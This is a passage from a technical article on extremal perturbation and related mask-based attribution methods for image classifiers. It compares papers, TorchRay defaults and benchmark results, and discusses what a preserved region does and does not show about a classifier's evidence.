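Smoothness limits how quickly a mask can change but not how many pieces it has. In a photograph of impalas, Fong and colleagues found that evidence from several animals accumulates as the mask's area grows. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, consider this a drawback because the pieces can also be fragments of one object. They instead describe the mask as a single closed outline around a movable centre, using 13 numbers in their experiments. The outline cannot break up, but it also cannot have holes or deep notches, and it fits elongated objects badly. Pictures with several objects need several outlines.

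Karimzadeh and colleagues also say that smoothing a low-resolution mask reduces its fidelity, or how accurately it reflects the classifier's reasoning. Their results do not establish whether this is true. On 100 ImageNet pictures and a standard classifier, the smooth masks scored 0.091 for faithfulness and the outlines scored 0.050, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Testing the claim would require a comparison with a mask without smoothing, which they did not include.

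*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison on 500 ImageNet pictures by counting the edges that appear in the masked picture but not in the original. The TorchRay masks produced almost none, while masks without a smoothness constraint produced very many, in one case enough to form an artificial barn. The unsmoothed masks also used random noise instead of blur and a size penalty instead of a fixed area, so smoothness may not explain the whole gap.

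The same researchers point out that when the evidence is finer than the kernel, a smooth mask always keeps its surroundings too, and a reader can't tell from the mask which of the two the classifier used. A disc 46 pixels across, for example, cannot keep a porcupine's quills and drop the grass between them. One of the researchers' examples is a photograph of a child playing a harp, in which the strings and the child overlap. Their method, ShearletX, breaks the picture into edge-like elements of many sizes and directions and masks those elements instead of pixels. It kept the harp without the child, and the classifier still recognised a harp.

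Kolek and colleagues also scored each method by the share of the class probability it retains, divided by the share of image information it retains. ShearletX beat the smooth masks under all three of their definitions of information. One definition adds up the pixel values of the masked picture. ShearletX minimises this sum directly, which gave it an advantage on that measure. It is also slower, taking 54 seconds per explanation compared with 12 for the smooth masks.

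The lemma guarantees that each mask varies smoothly across the picture (video masks must also vary smoothly over time), but not that the mask changes smoothly as the target area grows. The search starts from scratch for each area, so the 10% mask may not contain the 5% mask. Byra and Skibbe show an example in which the region jumps around as the area grows. They train one small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the target area and returns the mask value, and then apply a kernel filter modelled on that of Fong and colleagues. Because the same network produces the masks for all areas, the masks change more gradually from one area to the next. Retraining the network from different starting weights can still select a different region.

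### Blurring each pixel by its own amount

The finished mask determines how strongly to blur each pixel. A Gaussian blur replaces a pixel with an average of its surroundings, in which a pixel at distance d has weight exp(−d²/2σ²). A larger σ means a wider blur. Fong and colleagues set

σ(u) = σ_max · (1 − m(u))

so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets a blur half as wide as one at 0. In the code σ_max is 20 pixels by default.

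Computing a different blur for every pixel at every step would be slow, so the code prepares eight copies of the picture in advance, with blur widths of 20, 17.1, 14.3, 11.4, 8.6, 5.7, 2.9 and 0 pixels. Fong and colleagues call this stack a perturbation pyramid, although all the copies have the same size. A mask value m corresponds to position 7m in the stack, counting from 0 at the blurriest copy, and the code mixes the two nearest copies in proportion. For example, a value of 0.6 corresponds to position 4.2, so the pixel is 80% of the copy with width 8.6 and 20% of the copy with width 5.7. This mix closely approximates the exact blur, which would have a width of 8. It also gives the search a simple gradient, since a small change in m shifts the pixel from one copy towards the next.

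Many other methods use only one blurred copy, x̃, and compute m·x + (1 − m)·x̃. Byra and Skibbe do this, as does *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), a recent method for video. The two approaches agree at mask values of 0 and 1 but differ in between. At a mask value of 6/7, the single-copy mix keeps 86% of the contrast of fine stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, while the pyramid keeps 8%, because even a narrow blur nearly erases stripes that fine. A grey mask in a single-copy mix can therefore let through much of the fine detail in a region it is supposed to remove. The pyramid largely prevents this, but it also removes a tenth of the stripes' contrast at a mask value of 0.985, the highest that the middle of a large region reaches.

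Karimzadeh and colleagues keep the blur fixed to avoid artifacts that depend on the mask. Their outlines end up nearly binary, so few pixels have intermediate values and the choice matters less for their method. They give σ as 20 but compute the blur in a window only 21 pixels wide, which reduces the effective σ to about 6. Blurs reported with the same σ in different papers may therefore remove very different amounts of detail.

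Instead of blurring the picture, the user can fade it to black by multiplying each pixel by its mask value. Facebook's documentation describes the same eight-level stack for fading, where mixing the levels is exact. "Black" means an input value of zero, which is the dataset's average colour if the user has already subtracted that average, as is common. Fading also removes evidence that blurring leaves in place. For example, a plain blue sky looks the same after a blur, so a classifier that relies on the blue keeps that evidence whatever the mask value.

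## Running the search on an image and checking the result

The fixed area, the smooth mask and the blur fit together in a short loop. With x as the photograph and c as the class to explain, the published search runs as follows:

```
target = score(x, c)
for a in 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80:
    grid = 1 in every cell
    velocity = 0
    λ = 300
    for step in 1 to 1600:
        mask = smooth_max_convolution(grid, T = 1/20)
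        picture = blur x wherever mask is low
        objective = score(picture, c) − λ · area_loss(mask, a)
        g = gradient of objective with respect to grid
        velocity = 0.9 · velocity + g
        grid = grid + rate · velocity, clipped to the range 0 to 1
        if step is 533 or 1067: λ = 2 · λ
    save mask and score(picture, c)
report the smallest a whose saved score is at least target
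```

The velocity line applies the momentum of 0.9. Each step keeps most of the previous step's movement, which smooths out gradients that change direction between steps.

Fong and colleagues do not give a value for the rate on pictures. Facebook's TorchRay code uses 0.01, and several of its other defaults differ from the paper:

| Setting | 2019 paper | TorchRay default |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per area | 1,600 | 800 |
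| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9, with dampening of 0.9 |
| λ | 300, doubled twice to 1,200 | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at every step, to about 4,900 |
| Area loss | sum over pixels, as printed | mean over pixels |
| Areas | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | 10% only |
| Mirror flips | none mentioned | every second step |

Dampening changes the velocity line to 0.9 · velocity + 0.1 · g, which is a running average of the gradients instead of a running total. Using the same rate of 0.01 with plain momentum therefore moves the cells up to ten times as far at each step.

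In TorchRay's code, λ passes the paper's final value of 1,200 about halfway through the run and ends at four times that value. By then, splitting the square region from the earlier example in two improves the objective only if it raises the raw score by about 14 points, compared with 3.4 under the paper's settings. TorchRay's defaults therefore favour a single compact region more strongly than the paper's settings do.

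The mirror flips apply to the whole blurred picture, so the preserved region has to work whether the porcupine faces left or right. This makes the search less likely to produce a pattern that disrupts the network in only one orientation.

The paper and the code both start with every cell at 1, but a figure caption in Fong and colleagues' supplement describes a mask that starts at 1/2. The first gradients then come from a photograph blurred everywhere with a width of about 10 pixels, instead of an almost untouched one, and fine evidence such as quills may already be gone. Gradient descent can settle on different masks depending on where it starts, so anyone reporting a mask should also report the starting value.

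After the search, running the classifier once more on the masked picture confirms the target's score and shows whether another class now scores higher than the target. TorchRay also has an optional contrastive reward, which addresses this during the search by subtracting the highest score among the other classes from the target's score. With this reward, the earlier region that scored 12 for the target against 13 for another class gets −1, while the one that scored 6 against 0 gets 6.

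### The cost of a sweep

Each step needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Six areas at 1,600 steps each need 9,600 passes of each kind for one class in one photograph. The hybrid objective doubles both numbers because it scores two edited pictures at each step. With TorchRay's 800 steps, the preservation version needs 4,800 passes of each kind. The code processes all the areas in one batch, which saves time on a graphics card but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

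A user who wants only the optimal area can start with the smallest area and stop at the first success. For the 44 labelled pictures whose optimal areas appear in the table above, this would take an average of 2.75 searches (about 4,400 passes in each direction) instead of six.

Karimzadeh and colleagues measured 6.08 seconds per picture for the smooth masks on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM++, which needs only one backward pass. Six seconds is practical for studying a few puzzling predictions, but running a benchmark takes much longer. The 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, at four areas with the hybrid objective and 1,600 steps, require at least 63 million forward passes for one network.

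### A black box that must supply gradients

People often call extremal perturbation a black-box method, and it is one in the sense that the search doesn't examine the network's layers or need rules for handling them. But it does need the score and the score's gradient with respect to the input image, and it uses that gradient to compute the gradient for the grid. Facebook's documentation therefore places the method on the border between black-box and white-box approaches.

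Not needing to know the layers is an advantage when architectures change. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods, not including extremal perturbation, on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers. A vision transformer splits the picture into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Two of the methods derive explanations from the attention mechanism, and they could be used on only one of the seven transformers. Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal feature maps by their gradients, ran on all of them but needed a different choice of layer for the plain transformer because the usual layer received no gradient.

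The search needs gradients, so it cannot be used on a classifier behind a web service that returns only class scores. In principle, a user could estimate the gradient by changing each of the 1,024 cells in turn, but that takes 1,025 forward passes per step, or 1.64 million for a single area.

Occlusion and RISE need only the model's scores, so they can be used in cases where extremal perturbation cannot. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the picture and records how far the score drops at each position. With the settings Fong and Vedaldi give in the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* (patches of 35 by 35 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 576 positions. RISE takes much more computation because it needs thousands of randomly masked copies. But occlusion tests only one patch at a time. If the picture contains several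 seals, covering any one of them may hardly change the score, and the map then makes every seal look unimportant.

### Turning several masks into a heat map

Many tests of attribution methods are designed for heat maps, in which every pixel has its own importance. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues combine masks of several sizes. For PASCAL VOC, they search for masks covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the image, add them together, and blur the sum with a Gaussian filter 9% as wide as the image's shorter side. For COCO, where the objects are smaller, they use 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10%.

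Suppose that the masks for the porcupine are nested:

| Part of the picture | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of quills | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Face | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rest of the back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quills come out on top because the search keeps them even when it has little area to spend.

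The final filter weakens this ranking. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the filter's width is about 20 pixels, which is the radius of a disc covering 2.5% of the picture. Filtering such a disc lowers the value at its centre from 1 to 0.39, while a disc covering 20% keeps 0.98. Large masks therefore contribute more to the peak than small ones. If the 2.5% mask landed away from the other three, and those three shared a centre, its peak would be 0.39 and theirs would be 2.48, so the highest point of the heat map would lie outside the region that the search chose first.

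### The pointing game, network by network

Fong and colleagues used these heat maps for the pointing game, with the hybrid objective. They tested two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, both trained further on the classes of each collection. Facebook Research later published a second set of results for the method, averaged over three runs, on its *Benchmarking* page, along with the score for always pointing at the centre. On that page, a point counts as a hit if it lies within 15 pixels of the object. All figures are percentages.

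| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 55.6 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.6 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbation, 2019 paper | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
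| Extremal perturbation, later average | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

(Excitation backprop passes the score back through the network layer by layer, and its contrastive version subtracts the signal for the other classes. The RISE row repeats figures from that method's own paper, whose VOC test left out some difficult objects.)

Extremal perturbation comes first in only one of the four columns, VOC07 with VGG16. On ResNet50 it trails contrastive excitation backprop by 4.3 points on VOC07 and 2.8 on COCO. On the harder VOC07 pictures it trails Grad-CAM by even more, 73.4% to 82.3%. Fong and colleagues fairly call the method "competitive", but the table doesn't show that it locates objects best.

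The two rows for extremal perturbation differ by as much as 2.6 points for the same network and pictures, more than the method's 1.4-point lead over RISE on VOC07 with VGG16. The method still ranks first there in the later results, though RISE also scores slightly lower in that set, at 86.9%. A lead of one or two points in this test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

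The scores are much higher than the 37.5% that the 2017 method reached on COCO, although that result came from a third network, GoogLeNet. The new heat map also combines masks of four sizes, unlike the old method's, so the area constraint does not account for all of the improvement.

### Randomising the weights

An attribution method could score well at the pointing game by finding conspicuous objects without regard to the classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation cannot have depended on what the network learned.

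Fong and colleagues ran the test on VGG16 with the hybrid objective instead of the preservation objective they used for most of their published masks. In the cascading version, they randomised the last layer first and worked back towards the input until they had randomised every learned layer. They report that the masks became significantly different, but they provide only pictures for the reader to compare and no measure of similarity.

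In their supplement, the masks look random only once the randomisation reaches a convolutional layer, conv5_1 or conv4_1. By then, it has already covered all three fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn visual features into class scores. Once those layers are random, the network can no longer tell a junco from an Irish terrier, but the masks still do not look random.

Fong and colleagues explain that the output neuron now computes a random combination of features from the last convolutional layer, and those features still respond to objects. A search that maximises the neuron's output will tend to keep the parts of the image that contain strong features. This is the correct behaviour for the scrambled network, and the test shows that the masks depend on the learned weights. But the result also means that a mask that fits neatly over the bird is weak evidence that the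 network has learned what a junco looks like.

### Masks over channels

The same search works on the intermediate layers of a convolutional network. Each layer holds a stack of maps called channels, and each channel records where a learned pattern occurs. Fong and colleagues took a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels and gave each channel one mask value. They then looked for the smallest number of channels that keeps the class score at its original level while the mask sets the rest to zero. Channels have no spatial order, so this version uses the sorted area loss without the smoothness constraint. It takes 300 steps for each of 21 sizes. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, the smallest number was 25. To make such results readable, the researchers synthesised images that excite the kept channels. They also averaged the masks over all pictures of a class and found channels that seem specific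 to it, such as channel 466 for chickadees.

In 17 of the 40 labelled pictures in the supplement, a single channel was enough. This may mean that the class score does not depend on the other 527 channels. Or it may be because zeroing nearly the whole layer gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and they may respond with high scores for many classes at once. Checking the top class after masking would help distinguish these explanations.

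### Whether the maps help people

None of these tests involves a user. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a classifier, ResNet-34, had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation: a Grad-CAM map, a summed extremal perturbation map, the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class, or a map from a salient-object detector that knows nothing about the classifier. (An earlier study by Shen and Huang had shown participants extremal perturbation maps together with two other kinds, so it could not isolate the effect of any one.)

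The pictures came from either ImageNet or Stanford Dogs, a dataset covering 120 dog breeds that are hard to tell apart. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
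| Three similar training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, extremal perturbation had the highest average of the three kinds of map, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. On the dogs, people who saw its maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the label and confidence. Each set was designed so that the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, and a third of all the pictures were adversarial inputs. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

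When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in practice, the ImageNet groups with maps beat the classifier's own confidence threshold by six to eight points. People who saw no map achieved about half of this gain. On the dog pictures, groups with maps did worse than the threshold alone.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heat maps often cover a coarse region of the dog's body without pinpointing the feature that identifies the breed. Smooth masks are especially prone to this because their smallest sharp region is about a fifth of the picture wide. The method also fits the task poorly, because the search finds the evidence for whichever label it is given, so a wrong breed gets a plausible region on the same dog. The study's result is a reason not to use these maps for catching errors, but it is little help in judging whether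 they locate the classifier's evidence correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people's accuracy correlated with how well each map matched the labelled object, as measured by the pointing game and two related measures, on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The correlations for extremal perturbation were negligible, between −0.12 and 0.07, so a better pointing-game score does not indicate that a map will be more useful to the people reading it.

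### Newer networks

The 2019 rankings describe two convolutional networks, and later evidence suggests that they should not be applied to other networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked ten methods by pointing-game score on each of eight networks. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 but came last on one of the transformers.

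The researchers also found the pointing game too easy on their 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 92%, but a random point scored 61%, because the object's box usually fills much of the picture. Grad-CAM scored 100% on Swin-B, one of the transformers, even though only 51% of its map lay within the object's outline. The VOC07 results above probably have the same problem, since always choosing the centre of the picture scores 69.6% there. The same choice scores 27.8% on COCO, which leaves more room to tell methods apart.

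Karimzadeh and colleagues ran the smooth masks on DINO ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. On 100 ImageNet images, 76% of the mask's weight fell on the labelled object, compared with 81% for ResNet-50, so the method still finds objects on a transformer. It is unclear whether the masks reflect what the transformer uses, because the paper reports their faithfulness as −0.052 in one table and 0.010 in another (confidence interval −0.060 to 0.081). The experiment is also small and comes from a paper proposing a rival method.

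Recent comparisons on transformers often leave out extremal perturbation. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate search for each picture, but the paper's main tables compare eight other methods. The paper's own method trains a second network to produce the heat map, using the insertion and deletion scores as the training objective. Once trained, the network takes 0.016 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090. Each new classifier requires new training, so a per-picture search can still take less computing time for someone with only a few pictures to explain.

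The faster method can still produce adversarial masks. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could let the second network use fine artefacts to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore rank whole squares instead of single pixels, vary the size and position of the squares at random during training, and penalise isolated peaks in the heat map.

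## What a preserved region proves about a still image

A finished mask shows only that one classifier's score for one photograph reaches the threshold when the preserved region stays sharp and a copy of the photograph, blurred in one particular way, fills the rest. The region is therefore sufficient for that score under that blur. Fong and colleagues see the clear meaning of such tests as the advantage of perturbation methods, and they are right about this claim of sufficiency.

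The test does not show that the preserved region is the evidence for the class, that the classifier relied on it in the original photograph, or that the evidence is all in one place, though people usually interpret a mask in one of these ways.

### One region or several

A region is necessary if blurring only that region lowers the score. As the photograph of the seals showed, a region can be sufficient without being necessary.

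Two toy classifiers show what each objective does in such cases. Both take a picture made of ten equal patches, and the mask either keeps or blurs each entire patch. The first classifier outputs 1 if patch A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if both are visible. The table lists the best masks for one and two patches.

| Objective and area | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
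|---|---|---|
| Preservation, 10% | A or B (score 1) | Any patch (score 0) |
| Preservation, 20% | Any pair with A or B in it (score 1) | A and B (score 1) |
| Deletion, 10% | Any patch (score stays at 1) | A or B (score 0) |
| Deletion, 20% | A and B (score 0) | Any pair with A or B in it (score 0) |
| Hybrid, 10% | A or B (1 − 1 = 0) | A or B (0 − 0 = 0) |
| Hybrid, 20% | A and B (1 − 0 = 1) | A and B (1 − 0 = 1) |

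With the first classifier, preservation reaches the threshold at 10% and returns one patch, with no sign of the other. Deletion finds both patches, but only at 20%. The hybrid returns the same masks and values for both classifiers, so its result can't be used to tell whether A and B are alternatives or partners. The two scores inside the hybrid do differ between these cases. At 10%, both are 1 for alternatives and 0 for partners. Anyone who uses the hybrid should therefore report both scores as well as their difference.

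When two masks tie, the search settles on one of them by accident. Let s and t be the visibility of patches A and B, each from 0 to 1, and let the first classifier's score be s + t − st. The derivative with respect to s is 1 − t, and the derivative with respect to t is 1 − s. The search starts with everything visible, so both derivatives are zero and the score doesn't push the search towards either patch. Once the area loss happens to lower the visibility of one patch, the derivative for the other becomes positive, and the search starts to keep that other patch visible.

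Ties affect real networks too. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident. For one network, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images, and they traced this to how their search broke ties.

How often ordinary photographs contain several sufficient regions depends on how one counts. *One Explanation is Not Enough* divides each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searches for minimal regions that keep 90% of the original probability. It reports an average of 1.87 regions per picture if regions share no patches, and 4.51 if two regions may share one patch. But in its breakdown for regions that share no patches, 79% of pictures have only one and 18% have two or more, which implies an average of about 1.2.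 The two averages conflict, and the lower one is safer to rely on. Even the lower average may be an undercount, because the search extends regions using the patches that a heat map ranks highest. Tracking 15 candidate regions at a time instead of 3 raised the share of pictures with two or more from 13% to 18%.

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) describes a way to find several separate regions of a picture that each preserve the classifier's top class. The method divides the picture into 16 groups of pixels, removes the group whose loss changes the score least, and repeats the process with finer groups until any further removal would change the top class. It then removes the resulting region from the picture and searches the rest, stopping when what remains no longer gives the original class. In a photograph of an Egyptian cat,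 it found six regions, including one with the right eye and the stripes on the face, one with the left ear, and one with the stripes on the body. The researchers note that a different set of regions could also satisfy their definition.

Their counts also suggest that redundancy goes with accuracy. On the ImageNet validation pictures, the classifier was right 53.8% of the time when they found one region, 80.8% when they found two and 93.7% when they found ten or more. Across networks, the average number of regions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. A single mask therefore leaves out the most on the pictures that the classifier is most likely to get right.

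The threshold helps determine whether two regions count as alternatives, each sufficient on its own. Suppose each of two patches adds 10 to the target's raw score and the only other class stays at 0. One patch alone makes the target almost certain, so either is enough under a rule based on the top class or the probability. But the whole picture has a raw score of 20, so neither patch is enough under the 2019 threshold, and the optimal area covers both.

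Showing people several regions can help them predict how a classifier will respond to an image. *One Explanation is Not Enough* draws a graph of up to three sufficient regions and shows how the classifier's confidence falls as each loses patches. Participants predicted which of two partly covered versions of a picture would score higher. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), their accuracy rose from 57% without an explanation to 86% with the graph, while single heat maps brought no significant change. The graph was also interactive, and people did worse without the interactivity, so the number of regions does not account for the whole gain.

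None of this makes a single mask wrong, and a user can test for a second region by blurring the first and checking whether the score drops. In the porcupine photograph, deletion nearly eliminated the score, so little usable evidence was left outside the region. If the score had stayed high, the next step would have been to search the rest of the image for a second region.

### A masked picture is a new picture

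The second reading is that the region is what the classifier used when given the whole photograph. In the toy case where either patch is enough, blurring one patch at a time cannot show what the classifier used, because the remaining patch is still enough. A sharp patch in a blurred field may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is a practical problem.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much this matters on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from each picture, which contains 196 of them. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50 but dropped them from the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which is possible because a transformer accepts any number of patches.

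With half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network appeared to respond to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least conspicuous squares first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related one.

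They also ran a version of the 2017 mask search on ResNet-50, with black as the fill. When they blacked out the squares that the masks ranked highest, the predictions changed about as fast as with random squares. This is weaker evidence against the masks than it seems, because black squares disrupt the network wherever they fall, so the test barely separates good masks from bad ones.

Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. It also left enough information for the researchers to roughly tell the class of fully blurred pictures by eye. Their blur had a σ of 10 pixels, but its window was only 21 pixels wide, so the effective σ was under 6. TorchRay's default σ of 20 removes much more detail, so it should leave less information. But according to *Hide and Seek* (2026), which uses a blur of 20 pixels, a region's average colour largely survives, and pixels near the edge of a blurred area take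 in colour from just beyond it. In an extremal perturbation, the blurred surroundings therefore contain some colour from the preserved region near its edge.

Bias and leakage usually push the optimal area in opposite directions. The mask has to keep more of the picture if the blurred surroundings lower the target's score, and it can keep less if they still contain evidence for the target. The fill can also favour the target class directly. For example, black squares would be a poor fill for explaining "crossword puzzle" because they raise that class's score by themselves.

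The size of the bias depends on how much of the picture the mask removes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked pictures match those on the originals. They therefore recommend a separate correction for each masked share. In one medical imaging test, the correction reduced the gap between class frequencies on masked and original pictures from 0.170 to 0.0088. Filling the masked parts with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097.

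As the area grows from 5% to 80%, the classifier receives both more evidence and a more ordinary picture, so the curve of score against area doesn't separate the two effects. The linear correction only partly solves this problem. It is trained on random masks to restore the original prediction, so it may do so even when a mask has removed the evidence for that prediction.

No fill is neutral for every classifier. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies how the fill affects measures of explanations, lists eleven simple fills, including black, the dataset's average colour and shuffled pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite pictures, points out that a value of zero has no physical meaning in thermal images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours using a generative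 model to replace the removed part with plausible content. The result looks more like a real photograph, but the generated content could include the kind of evidence that the mask was meant to remove. The fill also affects the size of the region that is sufficient for the classification. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, more pictures had a sufficient region of a given size with blur than with black, perhaps because black creates false edges.

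An unfamiliar picture is a bigger problem for deletion than for preservation, because many kinds of damage can lower a score. A drop after deletion therefore need not mean that the classifier lost its evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) makes a similar objection to tests that count any change of class as a success, and instead measures the change towards one specific, plausible class. A damaged picture is less likely to keep a high score by accident, though an adversarial pattern can produce one.

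Carter and colleagues show that when nothing forces a sufficient set of pixels to be smooth, it can be hard for people to recognize. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and removed the pixels that mattered least to the classifier until 5% remained, or about 51 scattered pixels per picture. One network classified these remnants with 92.48% accuracy, compared with 92.52% for full pictures. Four people who tried the same task on 100 pictures averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, another network reached 90% confidence with only 9.14% of the pixels on average, and for a picture of a traffic light, those pixels were in the sky.

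The researchers then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels, reached 92.49% accuracy, and concluded that the pixels carry real statistical signals from the dataset. But the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels remained. Other results are also evidence against treating a sufficient set of pixels as the set the classifier used. Two search procedures found different sufficient sets. One network classified the remaining pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels.

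A smooth mask cannot show scattered pixels. A neat disc over the porcupine's face might contain a few dozen pixels that alone produce the classifier's response, and the disc's neat shape would come from the smoothing kernel. Carter and colleagues warn that explanations which favour what people expect to see can mislead them in this way. Supporters of smooth masks can reply that scattered pixels on a blank field are even less like a photograph than a sharp region in a blurred one, so the classifier's response to them is no better a guide to how it behaves in normal use.

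A stronger defence is that the user can change the intervention. If the same region remains sufficient with a wider blur, with the average colour and with another starting point, the result is less likely to come from the quirks of one fill. With a transformer, the user can also round the finished mask and drop every patch outside it. The gradient search cannot drop patches itself, because it needs mask values between 0 and 1. Jain and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares missing greatly reduced its bias. The retrained network is a different classifier, though, so its masks do not explain the original.

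### Evidence without a place

A mask always marks a region, even when the evidence has no particular location. In the 2019 supplement, Fong and colleagues found optimal areas of 40% for an alp and 60% for both a maze and a brain coral, which are patterns that can fill a whole frame. A second photograph of a vulture needed only 20%, far less than the one mentioned earlier, so the class name alone does not predict the area a picture needs.

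Texture can produce either a large optimal area or a small one. For a picture filled with coral, a classifier's score might be 20 times the share of the picture with sharp coral texture. Every mask of area a then scores 20a wherever it lies, and only the whole picture reaches the original score of 20. If the classifier instead responds to the best match anywhere in the picture, one small disc anywhere on the coral is enough to reach the original score. The search will then return a small optimal area with a precise but arbitrary location. In both cases, random masks of the same area would show that the location doesn't matter, because they would score as well as the optimised mask.

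Global layout is harder to detect. A blur of 20 pixels removes quills and fur, but a bright sky above dark ground remains visible. If the classifier relies on that arrangement, the evidence is present in every masked picture, so the method doesn't attribute it to any region. The optimal area can then be small even though much of the evidence is spread across the picture. A high score for the fully blurred photograph would suggest this problem.

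A preserved region also can't show whether a classifier relies on how objects are arranged. Suppose a smooth mask keeps a ball and a hoop in their original positions and blurs everything between them. The mask would be the same whether the classifier needs the ball above the hoop or just needs both objects in any arrangement. Distinguishing these two classifiers requires moving the objects, which extremal perturbation never does.

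Counting also shows that a region can be both sufficient and necessary without being the only evidence. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least three birds are visible, and a photograph shows five birds of equal size. Keeping any three birds gives a score of 1, while blurring those three leaves two and gives a score of 0. The hybrid objective therefore reaches its maximum of 1 for each of the ten possible sets of three birds. Repeating the search from different starting points might find several of these sets, but a single run would return only one, making those three birds look special.

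Real evidence often falls between these extremes. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, a classifier mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence along the coast. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a confidence of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%. The reflection alone was not enough. A mask that had to reach 80% confidence would include both parts but would not show that the fence mattered more.

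Small regions seem to be enough for most ImageNet pictures. About 80% have a region of at most ten of the 49 patches, roughly a fifth of the picture, that keeps 90% of the original probability. The small labelled sample from the 2019 supplement suggests the same, even with its stricter threshold. But ImageNet labels mostly identify an object in the picture, so these figures don't help much in predicting what a mask would reveal for a classifier of scenes, satellite images or tissue samples, where the evidence may cover the whole frame.

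### Checks before trusting a region

- Score the fully blurred picture. If it is already close to the threshold, the region adds little.
- Blur the region and keep the rest sharp. If the score holds up, search the rest for another sufficient region.
- With the hybrid objective, write down the preservation and deletion scores separately.
- Repeat the search from several starting values and measure how much the masks overlap.
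- Test the region with a narrower blur, a wider blur and at least one other fill. On a transformer, also drop the patches outside it.
- Score a few dozen random smooth masks of the same area. If they do nearly as well, ignore the location.
- Compare the masks for neighbouring areas. A region that jumps across the picture as the area grows is probably one of several.

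## Extending the mask through time

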